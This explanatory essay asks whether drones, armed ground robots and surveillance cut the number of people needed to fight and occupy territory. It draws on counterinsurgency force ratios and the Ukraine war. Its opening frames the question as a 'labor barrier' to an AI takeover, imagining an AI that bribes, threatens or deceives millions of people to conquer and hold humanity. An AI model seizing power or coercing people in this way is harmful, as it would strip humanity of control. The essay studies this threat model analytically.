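# Do drones, autonomous weapons and automated surveillance reduce the people needed to fight and occupy?

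## What work do fighting and occupying involve, and how many people has it taken?

Military automation is the use of machines to do work that soldiers, police officers and officials would otherwise do. Armies have long laid mines where they could not post sentries. In the last two decades they have added drones, remotely driven vehicles, weapons that use software to select targets, and cameras that recognise faces and number plates. Defence ministries that are short of recruits want to know whether these machines let a smaller force do the same job. Researchers who study the risk of an AI takeover, in which an advanced AI system seizes power from humanity, want to know whether such a system would need human helpers, and how many.

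The labor barrier is the claim that an AI could not conquer and hold humanity because the work needs large numbers of cooperating humans. The strongest version holds that even an AI with better plans and weapons that won every battle would fail, because it would still have to control the defeated population. People have to search houses, guard bridges and power stations, find and arrest those organising resistance, feed them in prison, and keep the water and payroll running, in every town and for years. Greater intelligence does little to reduce the number of people this takes. Great powers with tens of millions of loyal citizens have failed at this work in far smaller countries, and an AI has no citizens. It could bribe, threaten or deceive people into serving it, but it would need millions of them, any of whom could desert, sabotage or inform, and they would have to keep obeying once they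 understood whom they served. Robots do not solve the problem if other people must build, fuel and repair them.

Military writers make much the same point about drones. An essay from the Hoover Institution distinguishes destroying things from exercising political control, which means controlling people and occupying land, and argues that control takes manpower whatever the weapons. Ferguson, in *Ghost in the Machine*, argues that a war for survival between technological equals escalates until only large numbers of humans can settle it. He also cites forecasts that pointed the other way. In 2014 the American general Robert Cone suggested that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030, and three years later the British analyst John Bassett predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. Bassett's forecast doesn't imply a smaller workforce,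 because an army could own more robots than soldiers while employing as many people as before. People also disagree about how soon robots could take over physical work in general; one speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thought humanoid robots were nowhere near what replacing people would require.

### The terms and the tasks

Denial means making an area too dangerous for the enemy to use, without controlling it oneself. Mines, for example, can stop trucks from using a road that nobody is guarding. Holding means controlling an area and keeping the enemy out, as a platoon does when it lives in a village, checks the cellars and drives off enemy patrols. Occupation is lasting control of a territory and its inhabitants by an outside force, such as American rule over a zone of Germany after 1945. A machine that is very good at denial may contribute little to occupation.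 Mines can close a road, but they cannot identify resistance members among the inhabitants or make people register for ration cards.

When a machine takes over a task, the result can be substitution, where the job takes fewer people in total, or displacement, where the people move to other tasks. Suppose an army moves its supplies with four trucks and four drivers, then buys driverless trucks that follow a lead vehicle. If it keeps one driver and lets three go, that is substitution. If the three drivers instead move to a depot, where they watch the trucks on screens and repair them, that is displacement. Fewer drivers may die on the road, which could be reason enough to buy the trucks, but the army still employs four people. Real cases can mix the two. If two technicians replace three drivers, for example, the army needs one fewer person.

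Fighting and occupying involve roughly eight tasks. Fighting takes finding the enemy, striking them, supplying one's own forces and holding ground. Occupying adds guarding (borders, depots, prisons, officials), identifying who lives in a place and who belongs to the resistance, arresting people, and administering the territory, from its courts to its refuse collection. A machine may take over one of these tasks without changing the others, so evidence about striking does not show whether machines can make arrests.

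### Soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants

The labor needed to control a population is usually measured by the force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Planners used to count troops per insurgent instead, and assumed they needed ten or fifteen. Richard Clutterbuck, writing in 1966 about the British campaign in Malaya, thought such figures were a dangerous illusion. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995) explains why planners count inhabitants. A government that wants to cut guerrillas off from food, money and information has to protect and watch everyone who might supply them. Those people live throughout the territory, and few of them are guerrillas. The number of posts, patrols and checkpoints needed therefore rises with the number of residents, and changes little if there are 5,000 guerrillas rather than 500.

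Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND research institute, then gathered cases.

| Case | Force and population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing, United States, 1993 | Sworn officers nationwide | 2.3 |
| US Constabulary, occupied Germany | One constable for every 450 civilians | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | About 20,000 for 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | About 115,000 for 20.2 million | 5.7 |
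| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 for 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | More than 111,000 for 5.5 million | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | About 32,000 for 1.6 million | About 20 |

He called the cases suggestive rather than definitive, and they do not all count the same people. The Cambodian figure covers only UN personnel. Including the roughly 60,000 local police they supervised would raise the ratio to nearly 9. Malaya's ratio of 20 includes about 71,000 police and special constables but excludes the 210,000 members of the Home Guard, not all of whom were armed or active at any one time. Including them would bring the ratio close to 60.

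The jobs also differed. The constabulary in Germany worked in a country that had surrendered, and its duties were mostly keeping public order and policing the black market. The UN in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing anyone. Punjab is the closest of these cases to ruthless conquest. Human rights groups accused the Indian forces there of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and the campaign still required a force of 115,000.

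The number planners quote most often is higher than most of these. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual, *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006), puts most recommendations at 20 to 25 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents of the area of operations, counting the host country's own forces as well as foreign troops. It describes 20 as a common minimum, but warns that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation and that no force level guarantees victory. The ratio became better known than the warning. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), many people credited the manual with the ideas behind the American "surge" in Iraq in 2007, under General David Petraeus, who had overseen the manual's revision. In 2009 a joint manual for all the US services qualified the endorsement of force ratios.

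The evidence for a threshold of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants is thin. In *Troop Density*, a study of seven operations written for the US Army, McGrath showed that the figure rests on some questionable assumptions. Statistical studies find that more troops help, though often not by much. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, Andrew Hossack and colleagues at the British defence ministry's laboratory analysed 34 conflicts since the First World War. They found that the government side had a 47% chance of success with ten counterinsurgents per insurgent, and a 77% chance with a hundred. Hossack's ratio compares troops with insurgents rather than inhabitants, so it doesn't directly test the 20 per 1,000 figure, but it gives an idea of how many more troops better odds can require.

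The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, did find a significant link between force density and outcome. It measured forces against the population of the area of operations and used a looser definition of success than other studies had. Some of the disagreement may also come from how governments allocate troops. If they send the largest forces to the hardest wars, the statistics will understate what the extra people achieved. More people probably do help, but nobody has found a number that is always enough. How hard the inhabitants resist seems to matter at least as much, since 2.2 per 1,000 was adequate in Germany but could not have compelled anyone in Cambodia.

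### The same ratio for the whole world

Applied to 8 billion people, the manual's minimum gives a very large number:

8,000,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 160,000,000

The CIA's *Field Listing* puts the world's active-duty military personnel at about 20 million in 2023. China has the largest armed force, with 2.035 million people, according to a ranking that the news site Censor.NET reported in *Ukraine ranks among top 10 armies in world in terms of size*. Force ratios include police, so this comparison should too. In *Estimating Global Law Enforcement Firearms Numbers*, Karp (2018) arrived at 19.3 million sworn officers worldwide, an undercount because he left out many small and specialised agencies. Soldiers and police together come to about 39 million, or just under 5 per 1,000 people worldwide, though some gendarmes may be in both totals. Even under a single command, they would supply only about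 a quarter of the 160 million.

This calculation illustrates scale and is not a forecast. It applies a ratio from contested campaigns to the whole world, as if every village were in revolt at once. At the German constabulary's ratio of 2.2 per 1,000, the total is under 18 million people, fewer than the world's existing soldiers. Karp's figures imply that existing governments police their populations with about 2.6 sworn officers per 1,000. Most of the difference between 18 million and 160 million therefore comes from a guess about how much people would resist. A conqueror that captured governments intact would also inherit their police, and those officers would count toward the conqueror's force under the manual's ratio.

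A conqueror could also take countries one at a time, moving the same troops on as each place grew quiet. Quinlivan considered a version of this, in which a force secures a few areas and spreads outwards, and pointed out that the obvious starting places, capitals and ports, are now often cities of more than a million people. A conqueror who didn't care about the inhabitants' safety would save some labor, since much of the work of counterinsurgency troops is protecting them, but judging by Punjab, harsh methods still take a great many people. All these ratios are for soldiers with twentieth-century equipment. Better machines might lower them, which the 160 million figure does not take into account.

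Other omissions push the number up. Outside troops serve in tours and go home between them to rest and retrain, so each post takes several people. Quinlivan calculated that if a fraction *f* of the force is deployed at any time and a tour lasts *t* months, a soldier has *t* × (1/*f* − 1) months between tours. For six-month tours, that is 24 months with a fifth of the force deployed and 12 with a third. An army that stays within this range needs three to five soldiers in total for each one in the occupied country. Quinlivan estimated that keeping 10 soldiers per 1,000 residents in a single city of a million could require about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions, and he concluded that many countries are too big for outside forces to stabilise.

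Fighting and occupying also require people who never patrol. Troops in a poor country with few roads and warehouses need a larger supply organisation behind them. Police forces need support staff too. American law enforcement agencies had 933,142 employees in 2016, of whom 652,936 were sworn officers. That is 43 other staff for every hundred officers. A force ratio that counts only soldiers and sworn police leaves out the clerks, dispatchers and technicians, as well as everyone who makes the equipment.

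Machines can move work into these uncounted places, so whether automation lowers the labor barrier depends on the total number of people needed for a given result, not the number in danger. The comparison has to keep the result the same, whether that is a stretch of front held, a border closed or a city policed, and include the pilots, mechanics, analysts and factory workers the machines require. If an army replaces a sentry on a wall with a camera run by two technicians, the sentry is safer, but the army needs one more person to guard the wall.

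## Can drones hold a front line without infantry?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to use drones for much of the work of finding and striking the enemy. Ukraine now guards some stretches of its front with one or two soldiers per kilometre, where armies used to station hundreds. Drones prevent either side from crossing the ground between the armies in large numbers, but they have not held that ground by themselves. Small groups of Russian soldiers keep getting through and hiding in cellars until someone removes them, and when Ukraine retook territory in 2026, soldiers had to go in and occupy it.

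### How a kill zone works

The kill zone is the belt on both sides of the front line where drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. Reconnaissance drones watch it around the clock. In NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), Taras Myshak, an officer in a Ukrainian assault brigade, said one group of soldiers needed four hours to walk a kilometre because they had to hide every time they heard a drone and wait for it to pass. Darkness does not hide soldiers from the drones' thermal cameras, which pick up body heat, and Myshak thought moving at night was even more dangerous.

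An army also has to pass what a drone films to someone who can shoot. In August 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry required all units to use Delta, software that combines drone video, sensor readings and weapons in one live picture, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). A pilot using Delta can attack a target within minutes of another unit spotting it.

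The usual weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies through its camera and usually destroys in the attack. It carries 1.5 to 5 kg of explosive, which can kill a man in the open but may do nothing to a good bunker. In Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*, a Ukrainian drone officer with the call sign Rumyn said that ten FPV strikes on strong cover can achieve less than one flight by a heavy bomber drone with a payload of tens of kilograms. Drones also lay mines. Rumyn said that in one recent Russian assault, drone-laid mines destroyed two armoured vehicles before they reached their objective, and drones then attacked the infantry who had been riding inside. CEPA's *Trenches and Razor Wire* describes how Ukrainian planners use obstacles to create "kill pockets", small areas that stop attackers long enough for drones and artillery to hit them, while the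 defending infantry stay out of sight.

Behind the front, drones attack supply, and a position that gets no water, batteries or replacements weakens even if nobody assaults it. Rumyn called driving to within 5 km of the line "a lottery", so his brigade sends food and ammunition by heavy drone or by ground robot, which somebody usually drives remotely. Russia's elite drone group, Rubikon, specialises in cutting roads about 20 km behind the Ukrainian front and in killing drone pilots. By May 2026 Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian trucks more than 160 km from the line.

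The belt has grown quickly. Rumyn put its depth at 3 to 5 km in 2023-24. By mid-2026 it had reached 20 to 25 km on each side of the line near Pokrovsk, in the Donetsk region, according to Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose corps defends that sector. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* he predicted 30 km by the end of the year. Other estimates from 2026 range from 10 km to more than 30 km, partly because the danger fades gradually with distance.

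Drones now cause most of the casualties. Lasiichuk attributed 70 to 80% of the damage on both sides in his sector to drones and less than 30% to artillery, roughly the reverse of 2022. The blogger Noah Smith cites an estimate of about 96%, but only for Russian casualties. Several experts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *What Ukraine’s fifth year of war will really look like* still considered artillery critical for Ukraine and warned against neglecting it.

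### Counting the forward infantry

Rob Lee, an American analyst who lives in Ukraine, told NPR in October 2026 that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front. They sit underground in groups of two to four, hundreds of yards apart. Their main job is now to spot Russians and report them to drone operators further back, rather than to stop attackers themselves. Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* reports that commanders often order them not to shoot at Russians who walk past, because firing would give away their position.

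*Trench Art*, summarising an earlier trip by Lee and Michael Kofman, reports six infantry per kilometre in some sectors, where a battalion of several hundred would normally stand. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports even thinner lines, with at most 12 fighters on 5 to 10 km. The table applies each density to the whole front, which is about 1,200 km long, and includes a battalion of 300 per kilometre for comparison.

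| Density | Soldiers per km | Over 1,200 km | Share of an army of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 fighters on 10 km | 1.2 | 1,440 | 0.14% |
| 12 fighters on 5 km | 2.4 | 2,880 | 0.29% |
| Six per km | 6 | 7,200 | 0.72% |
| One battalion of 300 per km | 300 | 360,000 | 36% |

The first three rows underestimate Ukraine's forward infantry because they apply the troop density of the thinnest sectors to the entire front. But even a number several times higher would be a tiny part of an armed force of roughly a million people.

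Some of the soldiers outside the forward holes are infantry. If each post takes three to five people to allow for relief, as Quinlivan's arithmetic for overseas tours implied, the 7,200 in the holes become at most 36,000. Trench Art puts the shortage of trained infantry at about 100,000 and suggests that Ukraine has half of what it needs, which would mean that it has about 100,000. Most of those must be resting, training, recovering from wounds or holding positions further back. The remaining 900,000 or so include gunners, drivers, mechanics, medics, staff officers, the crews who shoot down long-range drones over the cities, and the drone pilots who do most of the killing. One sergeant whom NPR interviewed commanded 26 drone crews. A count of soldiers in forward holes leaves all of these people out, so a fall from 300 per kilometre to six does not show that the army needs fewer people. Much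 of the fall could reflect a shift of people into other roles or positions further back.

### Choice and shortage

Ukraine's lines are thin partly because it is short of soldiers. Front-line units often operate at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%, according to Livingstone. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000. *Strategic positional deadlock* (2026), from SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre on eastern Europe, attributes the shortage mainly to the mass emigration of men of fighting age. It argues that the front is deadlocked both because neither side can build reserves and because of technology.

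But a commander with plenty of recruits would not want to pack them into the forward line either. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) compares two positions a few hundred metres apart near Pokrovsk, where Édouard Maurin fought with a volunteer platoon in January 2025. The first was an open trench, 80 metres long, whose location the Russians knew. The first soldiers to enter it had suffered massive losses at once. The platoon's first eight men were out of action within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. The second position was two camouflaged holes in the undergrowth with three riflemen in each, two radios, and a drone that brought water and ammunition. The six riflemen held it for ten days against the same assault and inflicted dozens of casualties, while drones and artillery struck the Russians they had pinned down. They also had better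 cover, and Maurin doesn't claim that one fight settles the matter, but sending more people into the trench only produced more casualties.

Russia's behaviour supports his view. In the first three months of 2026 it recruited an average of 940 contract soldiers a day but still attacked mostly in groups of one to three. The Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army could mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front line.

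Two comments that RUSI, a British defence institute, published a day apart in February 2026 differ on how much manpower matters at the front. *Where do Ukraine and Russia stand on the battlefield* (2026) says manpower is "no longer the critical factor" and that Ukraine deliberately tries to keep people out of the most dangerous 5 km. *The 745 miles at the heart of the war with Russia* (2026) recommends strengthening the units at the front so that Russians cannot keep infiltrating once the leaves return in spring. Both could be right if the extra people belong behind the forward posts. The first few hundred metres are probably so empty mostly by choice, but a shortage of soldiers explains why so few wait further back to relieve the forward posts and catch whoever gets past them.

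### How soldiers get through

Infantry fighting vehicles used to carry large assault groups close to the Ukrainian positions. Such vehicles are now easy targets, according to Lasiichuk, so the Russians come on foot, in twos and threes, along riverbeds and tree lines. They prefer weather that keeps drones on the ground. Fog blinds ordinary cameras and weakens thermal ones. Cold drains batteries and can put ice on propellers, although it also makes warm bodies easier to see with thermal cameras. With so few infantry watching, a gap in drone coverage often leaves part of the line undefended.

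The Russian soldiers who get through head for an agreed rally point behind the Ukrainian posts, often a cellar or an abandoned dugout, and wait there for others. Once about a squad has gathered, they attack a Ukrainian strongpoint. The Institute for the Study of War calls the result a "pointillist" front, in which Russian and Ukrainian positions are mixed together and neither side has a continuous line.

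Euromaidan Press estimated in May that 60 to 70% of infiltrators die before they reach the Ukrainian lines. At that rate, 9 to 12 of every 30 men Russia sends would arrive, which may be enough to occupy a few cellars. Drones can make the ground extremely dangerous to cross, but a defender who wants to hold it still has to deal with the men who get through. Pilots can search for them and fly explosives into their shelters, but this takes time they need for other targets. A camera above a village can't show whether every cellar is empty, so people have to go in and check.

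Russia took Pokrovsk in a 22-month campaign in which drones attacked the roads that supplied the defenders while infantry slipped past the sparse Ukrainian posts. Even with drones, the advance would have been impossible without a large commitment of manpower, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, and other sectors had to go without those troops.

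Denial can still succeed if the attacker loses more soldiers per kilometre gained than it can sustain. The institute estimates that Russia took 76 casualties for every square kilometre it gained in December 2025, and 87 in January. Fedorov reported 156 per square kilometre in the Donetsk region and set a target of more than 200, which he thinks would make further advance impossible. Russian casualties reportedly exceeded recruitment every month from December 2025 into the spring of 2026. Not counting infiltrated areas, Russian forces advanced 2.9 square kilometres a day over the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 a year earlier. Drones might in time hold a line by leaving the enemy too few soldiers to infiltrate it, but Russia was still attacking as of the autumn.

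### Is the infantryman's age ending?

In February 2026, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, told the Chatham House think tank that the front had become a "robotic kill zone". Harding's *Ukraine front line reduced to 'robotic kill zone'* reports that he said the number of people able to work in the combat zone was minimal and still falling, and that robots tended to replace them. The infantry counts support his claim about numbers. Robots have carried out assaults and taken prisoners, which supports his claim about replacement, but drones in the air and dug-in soldiers still do most of the defending.

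Noah Smith went further in May, writing that the age of the human infantryman was rapidly ending. But he conceded that holding territory still takes humans, even if they mostly hide in dugouts for months, because drones cannot yet seal it off well enough. The economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* and agreed that an army with drones will wear down one without them. He was less sure what happens when both sides have them. He argued that victory would still require someone to occupy, supply and hold ground, and suggested that ground robots might determine which side can do so.

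DeLong and Smith disagree less than their language suggests. Both expect people to remain on the front line for now, but they disagree about whether robots will soon replace the last few. The more immediate problem for the labor barrier is that a conqueror has to enter the ground it has emptied and stay there, while an army that only defends can accept a no man's land.

### The offensives of 2026

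Ukraine tried to do that several times in 2026. The largest attempt began by 29 January on the Oleksandrivka axis, where the Dnipropetrovsk, Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia regions meet. Ukrainian forces had spent months striking air defences, drone crews and supply routes. In February, according to a Russian military blogger, they flew 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector 20 km deep. Armoured vehicles then drove in, and by March some were 19 km behind the positions where observers had last seen Russian troops. SpaceX cut off the Russians' access to its Starlink satellite internet on 1 February, which helped, but the attack had already started. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in October that the operation had retaken more than 800 square kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*.

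The Institute for the Study of War calculates that Russia suffered a net loss of 116 square kilometres in April, though it still gained more than Ukraine over the first five months of the year. The Russian exile outlet Meduza's charts showed the balance in Russia's favour throughout. When a reader asked in August why they differed from the institute's figures, the outlet replied that it relies only on video whose location it can confirm (Meduza, 2026). Some disagreement is unavoidable because the two sides' positions overlap. Kofman, cited by Re: Russia, calls control of the drone-dominated strip conditional because it keeps changing hands. When the institute includes infiltrated areas, it puts Russia's advance from January to late May at about 4.6 square kilometres a day, compared with 2.9 through April without them. Measuring how well drones hold territory therefore requires deciding whether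 a few soldiers hiding in a village have captured it.

The second operation, Vivaldi, took place north of Sloviansk, where the Russian defence depended on drone operators and electronic warfare crews, who jam and locate radio signals. The Ukrainian 3rd Army Corps began preparing in May and choked off supplies to these units over the summer. Its assault troops then retook more than 200 square kilometres, by Zelenskyy's count, and captured over 250 Russians. *Drones have not killed tank* (Mukhina, 2026) cites a Ukrainian analyst who took the operation as proof that armour can still work. *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (Meduza, 2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from published videos, which show small groups infiltrating 10 to 15 km and no hint of manoeuvre warfare. Outsiders can't settle this because the corps has kept its methods secret. On either account,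 troops still had to take the ground after drones had worn down the defence. The third operation, VELES, near Kupiansk, relied on people even more. Ukrainian troops travelled more than 15 km through tunnels and came up behind the Russians, killing over 100 and capturing more than 30.

None of this has restored large-scale manoeuvre. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) interview in August, Dara Massicot rejected the word "stalemate" for the war as a whole but thought it fitted armoured manoeuvre, since neither side could really use tanks any more. Russia's elite drone units narrowed Ukraine's lead in 2025 but did not produce a decisive breakthrough, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026).

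By the autumn some Ukrainian units were getting vehicles through again, but only under drone escort. *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (Axe, 2026) describes a tank covered in anti-drone spikes and an American-made fighting vehicle that survived a trip to the front because friendly drones protected them. Two assault-regiment commanders have turned the idea into a tactic called Phalanx, which The New York Times described in early December. According to a summary of that report for Russian state media, *NYT* (Мулько, 2026), the regiments cut the Russian supply lines, destroy the drone teams, and send in armoured columns under drone cover. The armour draws fire so that infantry can advance. Germany has put up $430 million for drones, vehicles and equipment. The limits the Times found include the tanks' continued vulnerability and Ukraine's shortage of people,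 according to Lenta.ru's *ВСУ захотели выйти из «дронового тупика» и столкнулись с двумя проблемами* (2026).

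## Can ground robots take over the infantry's work?

Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. The defence ministry counted 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) reports 31,398 in October. Armed robots still carried out only dozens of assaults in September. Even in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion for ground robots, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

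The ministry's count may overstate the growth somewhat. Units log their missions in Delta and earn points for each one that officials verify, so they have a reason to record trips they might once have left out. Much of the growth came from units that had newly received robots. InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, puts the number of units with ground robots at 117 in January and 230 by early June. Each unit averaged about 64 missions in January and 61 in May. Up to that point, missions increased because the army equipped more units, each of which needs drivers and mechanics, rather than because each unit ran more missions.

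### The last miles of the supply chain

Trucks can take ammunition, water and batteries as far as depots behind the front. Soldiers then move the load to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry it on their backs. Every transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to spot. Bidochko points out that drones have made this worse by forcing units to scatter into small posts, each of which needs more batteries, jammers and building materials.

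Robots can replace many of the trips soldiers make on foot over this last stretch. The TerMIT, a common tracked model, carries up to 400 kg and has a range of up to 40 km (Melkozerova, 2026, *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution*). If a soldier can carry 25 kg on top of his weapon and armour, a full TerMIT replaces 16 trips. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Carrying those 300 tons on foot would take 12,000 trips through the kill zone. The brigade would never have sent soldiers on that many trips, and heavy aerial drones could have carried some of the load, but the robots are clearly doing work that would otherwise require many soldiers.

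RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, because people still operate them remotely. That seems right when a robot replaces a truck, since a remote operator replaces the driver, but less so when it replaces a line of porters. Robots also save labor indirectly, because an army that loses fewer soldiers on supply runs has fewer to replace.

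Evacuation is the clearest case of ground robots saving lives. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to fetch him before a seventh brought him back alive on a 64 km mission. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 per robot, so the six lost robots cost between $60,000 and $180,000. Six failed attempts by rescue teams on foot could have killed or wounded dozens of people.

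The robots have also taken over some of the engineers' work. One TerMIT laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before Russian drones destroyed it, its manufacturer told Melkozerova. The Zmiy, a mine-clearing robot, covers 7,000 square metres a day, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*.

Russia uses supply robots too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that Russia has had to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 for the entire war. But if Russia did send soldiers back to supply runs, robots had been doing that work in their place.

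### Forty-five days with a machine gun

In December 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps released a video of a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, which the corps said had kept Russian troops from breaking through for 45 days. Operators from NC13, a company that specialises in armed robots, drove it from a shelter, according to ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025). The operator was about 10 km away, according to Washington Technology. Aerial drones watched the area, and the operator opened fire when they detected movement.

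NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, gave a more detailed account in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. No soldiers were posted with the robot, which moved between several positions when a local command post asked for it. Every two days it drove to a crew sheltering 4 km behind the front, who recharged it, reloaded it and serviced the gun. This took four hours at first and two once the unit had bought spare batteries, so the robot was away for roughly 4 to 8% of the mission.

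Zinkevych estimated that the robot did the work of three to six soldiers, Nasha Niva reports. He thought it was especially useful in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones couldn't see and the Russians tried to slip past. The robot had its own thermal camera, so its operator could still look for them. But someone had to be available to operate it day and night. With operators working in shifts, a maintenance crew and the pilots of the aerial drones, the mission may have needed as many people as the robot replaced, though they were much less likely to die.

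The Ukrainians held the ground, and the Kyiv Post reports that the robot was eventually relieved. Nearly all the details come from the unit, which raises money from the public for its robots. Published dates for the mission range from the summer to December 2025. If the account is accurate, one machine gun with good surveillance can stop small groups from crossing open ground for weeks. It would have had more trouble with a Russian soldier who reached a cellar, because it could not follow him down the stairs.

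### The position that surrendered

On 13 April 2026 Zelenskyy announced that, for the first time in the war, unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position, without infantry or Ukrainian losses. In *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), experts told The Moscow Times that the announcement was mainly a PR move but also reflected a real change in the fighting.

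Zinkevych, whose unit carried out the attack, told Melkozerova that it had happened the previous summer in the Kharkiv region. His operators sent two robots packed with explosives towards a fortified shelter, with aerial drones overhead. One robot blew up the entrance. As the other approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign to show they wanted to surrender. Aerial drones escorted two prisoners to the nearest Ukrainian position. An infantry assault group that had been waiting 5 km away then walked in and took control without firing a shot.

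Infantry did not take part in the attack, but they took the position afterwards. The result is still impressive, because attacking a fortified shelter is among the most dangerous things infantry do. The attack was also small. Army Recognition's *Ukraine captures Russian position using only drones in first-ever combat operation* put the number of defenders at 5 to 15, a guess based on the announcement, and Zinkevych mentioned two prisoners. The same article concluded that machines had replaced people only at the point of contact. In an earlier robot attack north of Kharkiv, the National Guard brigade Khartiia also sent people in afterwards to secure the position, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*.

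### Vivaldi and Lyman

During Operation Vivaldi, the counteroffensive north of Sloviansk, Ukrainian forces began flying ground robots across the kill zone. The Third Army Corps announced in September that the 3rd Assault Brigade's heavy drones had carried attack robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* explains that flying avoids the mines, mud and FPV drones that stop many robots on the way to a target.

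It isn't clear how much the robots contributed. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* describes them as kamikaze vehicles, which blow themselves up at the target and so cannot hold ground. In EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), a battalion commander describes a drone dropping a single explosive-carrying robot. Meanwhile, the corps was jamming Russian reconnaissance drones and shelling command posts, supply routes and reserves. Ukrainian troops then took the villages of Shandryholove, Derylove and Drobysheve. The corps said that "wars are won by infantry" and that it sends robots first to protect them.

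The largest ground robot assault reported so far took place near Lyman in early November 2026. Russian Telegram channels said that Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 robots, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight kamikaze vehicles. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reports that, according to the channels, Russian reconnaissance spotted the group, and FPV and bomb-dropping drones stopped it. By this account, the Russians kept their positions. The channels had reason to exaggerate the size of an attack they said had been beaten, but they also called it an alarm bell.

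In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. Ukraine could plausibly afford repeated attempts. Ukrainian manufacturers cited in a Hoover Institution essay say a brigade can buy 77 robots for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle, so 28 basic models would cost a little over a third as much as one vehicle. If every robot had its own driver, the assault took 28 operators, about as many people as an infantry platoon. An army could repeat such an attack many times without losing the operators, but it would still need a platoon's worth of people to drive the robots.

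### Tanks without infantry

Some people expect robots to hold ground routinely soon. The Hoover essay says that Ukraine increasingly uses combat robots to take and hold ground, and points out that they don't tire, eat or need medical evacuation. A soldier in a forward position needs regular deliveries of food, water and logs for his shelter, so replacing him with a robot also removes much of the supply work. The Third Army Corps' commander, Andrii Biletskyi, calls the replacement of infantry with robots the next revolution in warfare. In The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, he says that infantry already do only a tenth of the tasks they did before drones became widespread.

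A small fight near Dobropillya gives this view some support. Five Russian soldiers had infiltrated the Ukrainian lines and hidden in a few small buildings. Sparse infantry find such intrusions hard to deal with. Operators killed all five with two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers had to approach the buildings (Noone 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*). Machines can therefore do at least some of the work of removing infiltrators, if someone has found them and doesn't need to take them alive.

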